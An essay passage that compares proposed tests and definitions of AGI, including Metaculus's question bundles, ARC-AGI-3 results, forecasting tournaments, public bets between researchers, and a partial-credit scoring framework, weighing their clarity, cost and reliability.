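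The creator of Manifold's market on whether the strong question is too weak has a much broader standard. He will consider whether anything fundamental, other than a lack of computing power or resources, would stop the winning system from running a company, developing new medicines or fighting a war. This standard is closer to what many people mean by "general", but no administrator could run it as a test.

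### Where the components have misjudged systems

IEEE Spectrum points out that tests can overestimate or underestimate intelligence. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to cues from people around him. Other test takers seem stupid because they don't know the procedure or have trouble perceiving the questions.

Individual tests in these bundles have produced false positives, where a system passes without being generally intelligent. Unicorn passed one of the tests, but few people would have called it a general intelligence, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass on MMLU didn't settle any argument about AGI.

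These cases count against single tests, which defenders of bundles never trusted. No system is known to have passed a whole bundle, so there can't yet be a clear example of one that passed without being general. The closest available evidence favours bundles. GPT-4 did well on versions of three of the weak question's four tests, but GPT-4o, a later model from the same family, couldn't reach the first key in the fourth, the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Such a model might have passed, or nearly passed, a bundle without the game, which revealed a large weakness in perception and control that the other tests had missed.

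It is also easy to find ways a generally intelligent system could fail these tests. GPT-4.5 did far worse in the Turing test when it wasn't given a character to play. Under the old rules, a perfect virologist would have failed MMLU because of errors in its answer key. A chatbot may also reveal itself to a judge just by refusing a request.

The way researchers present a test can also affect how models rank. On four benchmarks, Desai and colleagues' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25 with those from an earlier study, compared with 0.74 on ten other benchmarks. The low agreement is probably because the earlier study showed the models examples of how to answer. Only three models appeared in both studies, so these correlations are very rough.

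Requiring every test makes a generally intelligent system more likely to fail the bundle. If such a system had a 10% chance of failing each of four tests for an irrelevant reason, and these failures were independent, it would fail the bundle 34% of the time. Adding tests makes a pass more convincing but a failure less informative, so a bundle is better at showing that a system has broad ability than at showing that it doesn't. The forecast date depends on both kinds of result.

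### ARC-AGI-3 and learning something new

ARC-AGI-3 tests the claim that benchmark scores reflect only skills learned from training data. It puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it.

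Counting actions measures how much experience a player needs, which is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence. ARC Prize expected machines to keep falling short of people on this measure. But GPT-6 Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline when it ran with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also invented a compact notation for recording the rules of each game. This result makes it hard to argue that the best models of 2026 only repeat skills from their training.

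Some ARC-AGI-3 games are public, so developers can practise on games of the same kind. ARC Prize's account contains no evidence that this explains Astra's result, but a test of new learning is less novel once people know the format.

Astra's score also depended heavily on the set-up. With ARC Prize's standard software, it scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting, 17.5% at the low setting and, oddly, 35.2% with reasoning switched off. With the software that preserved its reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Someone who saw only the 17.5% would have badly underestimated the model.

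ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. Krakauer would probably be less strict, since he compares testing a model without its usual tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different answers about whether Astra has essentially mastered the benchmark.

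When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it kept to that position after Astra's result. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Under that definition, a system isn't AGI if there is even one skill that people can learn and it can't, so no finite number of successes can prove that it is AGI.

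This is a much higher standard than the Metaculus questions use, and it would be useless in a forecasting question because nobody could ever resolve the question to "yes". But it weakens the inference from passing either bundle to general intelligence. If near-perfect results on games designed to require new learning don't establish general intelligence, it is hard to see how three familiar tasks and a 25-minute conversation could.

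### No test that everyone accepts

After OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with tests researchers have proposed. The society, which has a research conference and journal, concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

Proposed tests of general intelligence include Turing's imitation game, IQ tests, an employment test and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain. Another proposal automatically generates new interactive environments, which avoids the problem of a fixed list. These tests reflect different ideas of intelligence, and a system could do well on one without having been tried on the others. The AGI Society notes that some of the proposed abilities have never been directly tested in Astra.

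One expert quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* contrasts empirical claims about benchmarks with the announcement of an AGI era, which carries much more cultural and commercial meaning. Passing either Metaculus bundle would be an impressive empirical result. Calling it AGI would add the claim that the tests measure general intelligence, which the result couldn't support by itself.

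The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra only helped to formalise and check the solution, so it isn't direct evidence of what Astra can do. The unity clause in the Metaculus questions guards against the same mistake. Even a careful comparison can make it. The society's own table, for example, has no imitation game result for Astra and relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

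## Other bundles: bets, tournaments, partial credit and expert panels

Like Metaculus's two questions, several other bundles define AGI in a way that can be checked, but they use different tests, require a different number of passes or have different people decide.

### A tournament that left out the robot

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a four-month contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with an accurate record on shorter-run questions. One question asked when a unified "advanced AI" system would first meet four criteria, which a summary by FRI and Rose Hadshar lists:

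- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test
- answer questions across diverse fields with high competency
- show high competency on the interview-level problems in APPS
- learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less

FRI essentially took the strong question and replaced the model Ferrari task with the weak question's Atari game, so its bundle doesn't test physical skill.

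The median superforecaster expected such a system in 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The median expert expected it in 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, when Metaculus's median was 2040 for the strong question and 2028 for the weak one. A bundle without the robot should be easier than the strong question, yet both groups' medians were later. The choice of forecasters apparently affected the dates more than the robot requirement did, though only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered.

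A survey after the tournament defined AGI economically, as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour or transform the world just as profoundly. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, although the median date for passing the four tests was 2060. Different numbers of people answered the two questions, and the survey didn't reward accuracy, but the gap is too large for these differences alone to explain. These forecasters evidently thought a system could pass all four tests and still be far from replacing workers.

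The tournament also tried a question with no tests, asking when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, while experts gave 45.5% and 85%. One person's opinion is easy to obtain, but Bostrom could change his standard at any time, and he is unlikely to be alive in 2100.

The main weakness of all these forecasts is that they ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nobody has updated them since. Metaculus's median for the strong question is now November 2030, about four years before the superforecasters' 90% range for the easier bundle begins.

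### Barnett's bet on two markers out of seven

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, challenged people who thought that AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett had written the strong question, and two of the bet's seven markers used the same exams:

- over 80% in every subject of MMLU
- over 80% strict accuracy on the competition-level problems in APPS, with one answer per problem
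- over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a single training run that used more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed
- fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software

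Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of these happened by the deadline. They offered even odds for 1 January 2026, and 3:1 odds in their own favour for 1 January 2030. Tomás B. took the first bet, with each side staking $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, risking $1,500 against their $500.

Requiring only two markers makes the result depend on the easiest ones. If the markers were independent and each had only a 20% chance of happening, at least two would happen 42% of the time.

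Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, years before either deadline. Barnett did not think he had technically lost yet, but he expected to. The two mathematics markers seem to have been met before 2026, which would have been enough for them to lose.

Barnett's explanation of his mistake is more useful than the result. He had relied on descriptions of MATH as a difficult test, and downloaded the problems only after a model's score on it jumped suddenly. He then estimated that about 80% of them were routine. He had also missed the faulty test cases in APPS, and had not noticed that the cost of training runs was growing fast enough to reach his threshold in three and a half years. The only marker he still defended was the dishwashing robot.

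He also called the MMLU marker too easy, but he was probably wrong, because the virology answer key contains errors. A model couldn't fairly pass by memorising the key, since the bet excluded models that had trained on the test questions. The list therefore included markers that were much easier than Barnett had believed and one that was close to impossible.

Losing didn't persuade Barnett that AGI was imminent. He wrote that if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. If it meant radically transforming the human condition, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047. One commenter thought the early concession should have moved him much further, since the bet was supposed to test whether timelines were short. But the two sides disagreed about how benchmark scores relate to AGI, so a bet on benchmarks couldn't test that.

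The odds are also hard to read as probabilities. The post that provoked the offer had put the chance of short timelines at more than 30%, but a rational bettor would take the 2030 version only if she thought there was at least a 75% chance that two markers would be met. Barnett replied that the markers fell so far short of AGI that anyone who took short timelines seriously should think they were very likely to be met. Others pointed out that someone who expects a catastrophe has little use for winnings paid afterwards. One remedy is to pay that person in advance and have her repay the money with a premium if the world survives.

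### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus, who rejected Jensen Huang's claim about AGI, has sought bets of this kind for years. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over the future of AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. On 30 December 2024 Marcus agreed a smaller bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

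They divide the tasks into four that ordinary adults might manage, two for experts and four for the most proficient people. Following the order of their list, these are:

- **Ordinary adults:** understand a new film well enough to laugh in the right places and discuss its plot; do much the same with a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
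- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A system that did everything in the first two groups would pass only six tasks, so Brundage needs at least two more passes from the last group. One reader objected that three tasks in that group verge on superintelligence. If they do, Marcus could win even after AGI had arrived.

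The loser donates to a charity of the winner's choice. Marcus would give $2,000 and Brundage would give $20,000. At face value, this is a good bet for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20/22, or about 91%. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. However, both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

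The bet's terms provide for tests that nobody runs. A panel approved by both men can count a task as done if AI could have done it with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if no developer was interested in the task. The panel can consult anyone and take months to decide. The bet allows some tailoring to each task, though not ten completely separate systems, so its unity clause is looser than Metaculus's.

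There is no official count of the tasks met by late 2026, and the judges don't need one before the deadline. The closest thing is an estimate by Marcus, who is a party to the bet, and it covers only one model. Business Today reports that he thought GPT-6 Astra met one or two of ten points. These are presumably the bet's criteria, which the AGI Society says he cited in his reply to Huang.

The hardest tasks look most achievable in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution seems genuine, though nobody has formally validated it yet. If it proves correct, the judges could accept it as a Nobel-calibre discovery, or decide that one result in mathematics isn't a paradigm-shifting discovery in science.

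Astra's work on formalising that solution is also relevant to the proof-conversion task, but the task is stricter than it sounds. After a mathematician raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage eased the task by limiting it to proofs that build on existing computer-readable libraries. They then suggested testing a system on 20 papers and requiring it to convert all 20 correctly. A system with a 95% chance of converting each paper correctly would pass only 36% of the time (0.95^20).

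The creative tasks are likely to cause the most argument. A computer can check a proof, but the judges would have to decide for themselves whether a screenplay was of Oscar calibre.

### A score instead of a pass

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit. Dan Hendrycks had earlier led the creation of MMLU and APPS, and Marcus was among his many co-authors on this paper. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It measures this using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results.

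The ten areas taken from the theory are each worth 10% of the total and are divided into narrower abilities. Mathematics, for example, has five branches worth 2% each. GPT-4 got full marks for arithmetic, half marks for algebra and probability, and nothing for geometry or calculus, for a total of 4%.

| Area (10% each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8% | 9% |
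| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a long film | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Notice that a question rests on a false claim | 4% | 4% |
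| Visual processing | Rotate a shape mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

This shows progress that a pass-or-fail question would hide, since both models would have failed. It also shows that neither could store new experiences over the long term, an ability that no test in either Metaculus bundle measures directly.

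The framework specifies tasks instead of fixed datasets, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. This should help it stay useful longer than a question tied to APPS. But the grading is manual, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different totals. In August 2026 their website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no score for a 2026 model seems to have appeared elsewhere.

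One criticism is of the equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose to reward breadth. They concede that other weights could be reasonable. Changing the weights makes a moderate difference. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 51%.

Adding the scores together is a more serious problem, because strengths in some areas can hide a crippling weakness in another. In the paper's example, a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the full profile of scores as well as the total.

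*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a harsher calculation that penalises uneven profiles, and puts GPT-5 at about 24%. One ingredient is the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. In general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts and zero for culture. Its ordinary average was 80%, but its geometric mean was 6.3%. GPT-5 got half marks for culture, and its geometric mean was

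(1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.5)^(1/5) ≈ 87.1%.

So half marks in one part, worth a single percentage point of the original total, raised this figure from 6.3% to 87.1%. The 6.3% is also somewhat arbitrary. A true zero would make the product zero, and the published figure is consistent with replacing zero with one millionth, whereas one hundredth would have given about 40%. The paper's overall measure averages over a range of formulas, which should soften this effect, but the objection to simple addition is still more convincing than the 24% figure.

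Partial credit also doesn't remove the need to succeed in all ten areas, because only a score of 100% counts as AGI. A forecasting question could use a lower threshold, but its writer would have to explain why a system that scored, say, 90% but had amnesia should qualify.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares definitions of AGI as tools for settling claims. It rates this approach highly for its tested measures and precise human standard, but finds the definition ambiguous about whether a system may rely on someone to prompt it.

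Marcus has since objected to relying on benchmarks at all. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (early 2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that success on "fixed or curated task batteries" doesn't establish it. This is slightly at odds with his bet, in which he accepts success on eight of ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. But several of those tasks involve films, books or games that the system has never seen, so the objection applies less to them than to MMLU.

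### Asking a panel whether AGI exists

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked members for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked them to assume that this happened and forecast the year.

The definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

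The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional, and anyone who quotes it should say so. An expert who held all of these median views would put the overall chance at 50% only when the conditional chance reached 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, around 2057 or 2058. That is more than 25 years after Metaculus's date for the strong question, but the panel's definition is much broader because it covers every office job.

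Unlike a list of tests, an expert panel can settle the question even if no developer cooperates. A survey is cheap, and panelists can consider whatever evidence exists at the time, including how companies use the system. There is also no dataset that can become obsolete or answer key whose errors can block the result.

This approach loses clarity because nobody can test a system in every non-physical occupation. Panelists would have to form an overall impression, and two of them could disagree about the same evidence. The published wording is also inconsistent. It sets the standard as beating the 90th percentile in every occupation, but a footnote describes it as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The panel's membership will also change long before 2050.

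Panelists are also predicting one another's judgments. A panelist who expects a qualifying system in 2040, but thinks her colleagues will take five years to recognize it, should answer 2045. Readers who take that as her forecast for the technology would be wrong by five years.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) criticises an earlier question for the same panel, in which FRI asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. A forecaster who was certain that 60% would choose "slow" should answer 60%, but a reader could mistake this for a 60% chance that progress will be slow. The AGI question avoids that confusion by asking for the probability of a majority.

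The panel's record so far suggests that its dates may be late. Todd, who joined it in 2025, found that its experts, superforecasters and public members had mostly underestimated recent progress. For instance, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Because the same people would vote on whether AGI exists, they may also be slow to recognise it, though underestimating future progress doesn't prove that they would be.

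### Comparing the designs

The designs that should stay useful longest also rely most on human judgement. Numerical thresholds reduce disputes about how a question resolves, but they tie the question to tests that may turn out to be faulty or too easy.

| Design | Clarity | Resistance to ageing | Cost of testing | Exposure to disputed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's strong question | High for the exams, lower for the conversation and the car | Low, as it names two old exams | High, mainly because of the robot | Moderate, as administrators or a panel may have to decide |
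| FRI's 2022 tournament bundle | Similar to the strong question | Low, as it relies on APPS and an old game | Moderate, with no robot | Moderate, mostly over the Turing test |
| Bostrom affirming AGI | Low, as he can choose his own standard | High while he is available | Almost none | Very high, as one person decides |
| Barnett and Besiroglu's bet | High, with numerical thresholds for most markers | Low, as Barnett soon disowned most of the markers | Low for the exams, high for the robot and the car | Low for the exams, higher for training costs and driving errors |
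| Marcus and Brundage's bet | Low for the creative and scientific tasks | Fairly high, as it uses new films, books and games | Up to about $1 million of computing per task, plus labour | High, as the judges have broad discretion |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Moderate, with many specified tasks but no official grader | Fairly high, as graders can use newer tests | Moderate, as people grade by hand | High, as graders may disagree |
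| FRI's 2026 panel | Low, as nobody can check every occupation | High, provided that the panel survives | Low, as it needs only a survey | Very high, though spread across many people |
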